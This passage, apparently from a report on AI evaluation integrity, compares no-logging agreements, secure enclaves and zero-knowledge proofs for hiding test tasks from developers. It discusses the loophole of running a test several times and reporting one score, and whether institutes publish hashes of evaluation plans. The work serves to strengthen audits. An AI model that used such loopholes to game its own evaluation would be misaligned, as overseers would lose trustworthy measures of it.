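The same kind of proof could close the loophole in the sampling audit. *TRUCE* (2024) proposes that the owner of a private test give the auditor and the developer a commitment to the test, and later prove that the owner used that test on the model. An enclave makes an elaborate proof unnecessary, because it can check the tasks against the commitment before running them.

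Zero-knowledge proofs require far more computation than commitments, according to Karamuk and colleagues. Another drawback is that a developer using one to prove what its model answered still sees the tasks, because it has to run the model on them. Bucknall and colleagues found that the two main proposals for auditing models in this way both assume the developer can see the whole audit.

| Method | Does the developer see the tasks? | Whom the evaluator must trust | Main drawback |
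|---|---|---|---|
| No-logging agreement | It receives them but promises not to keep them | The developer | Nobody can check the promise |
| Secure enclave | No, if the enclave works | The chipmaker, the cloud company and whoever wrote the software inside | The pilot tested only a small model |
| Zero-knowledge proof by the developer | Yes | The developer, not to keep the tasks | Very high cost |

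An enclave seems the most promising of these for a reviewer that wants to hide its tasks. The proofs are better suited to checking that the developer sells the model it submitted.

None of them shows that a test happened only once. Under the *Double Blind Evals* procedure, the developer can't secretly run the test five times, because the reviewer has to approve each run. But the developer and reviewer could agree to run it five times and report one score. To rule this out, they could commit to the number of runs in advance, and the enclave could post a record of each run to a public log.

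### Whether anyone has done this

*Evaluation Cards*, the reporting checklist from June 2026, suggests that reports mention any canary strings or "hashes of non-public preregistration". The accompanying online tool leaves commitments made before a test to separate registration systems. That was a practical decision, because the tool collects what evaluators have already published, and they publish little. Across the 635 benchmarks it covers, the median benchmark has only about 11% of the documentation the researchers looked for.

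A search of research papers found no government institute or frontier developer that has published a hash of a hidden evaluation plan. One may have done so, because the search would miss a hash that appeared only on an institute's website or in a press release. Gracia's study is the nearest example, but he co-founded a small company, and he published his plans in full along with the results.

Karamuk and colleagues committed to 100,000 items in a fifth of a second on a laptop, so computing time can't be the reason an institute wouldn't publish a hash of its plan. The institute may be more worried that people will then ask when it is going to reveal the plan and why the final test was different.

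The UK institute already writes down its methods before it tests a model, and its US counterpart says it chose its benchmarks in advance, so both have documents they could hash. Neither would have to reveal its plan when it published the hash. If a plan had to stay classified, the institute could show it only to outsiders with security clearance, who could confirm publicly that it matched the hash.
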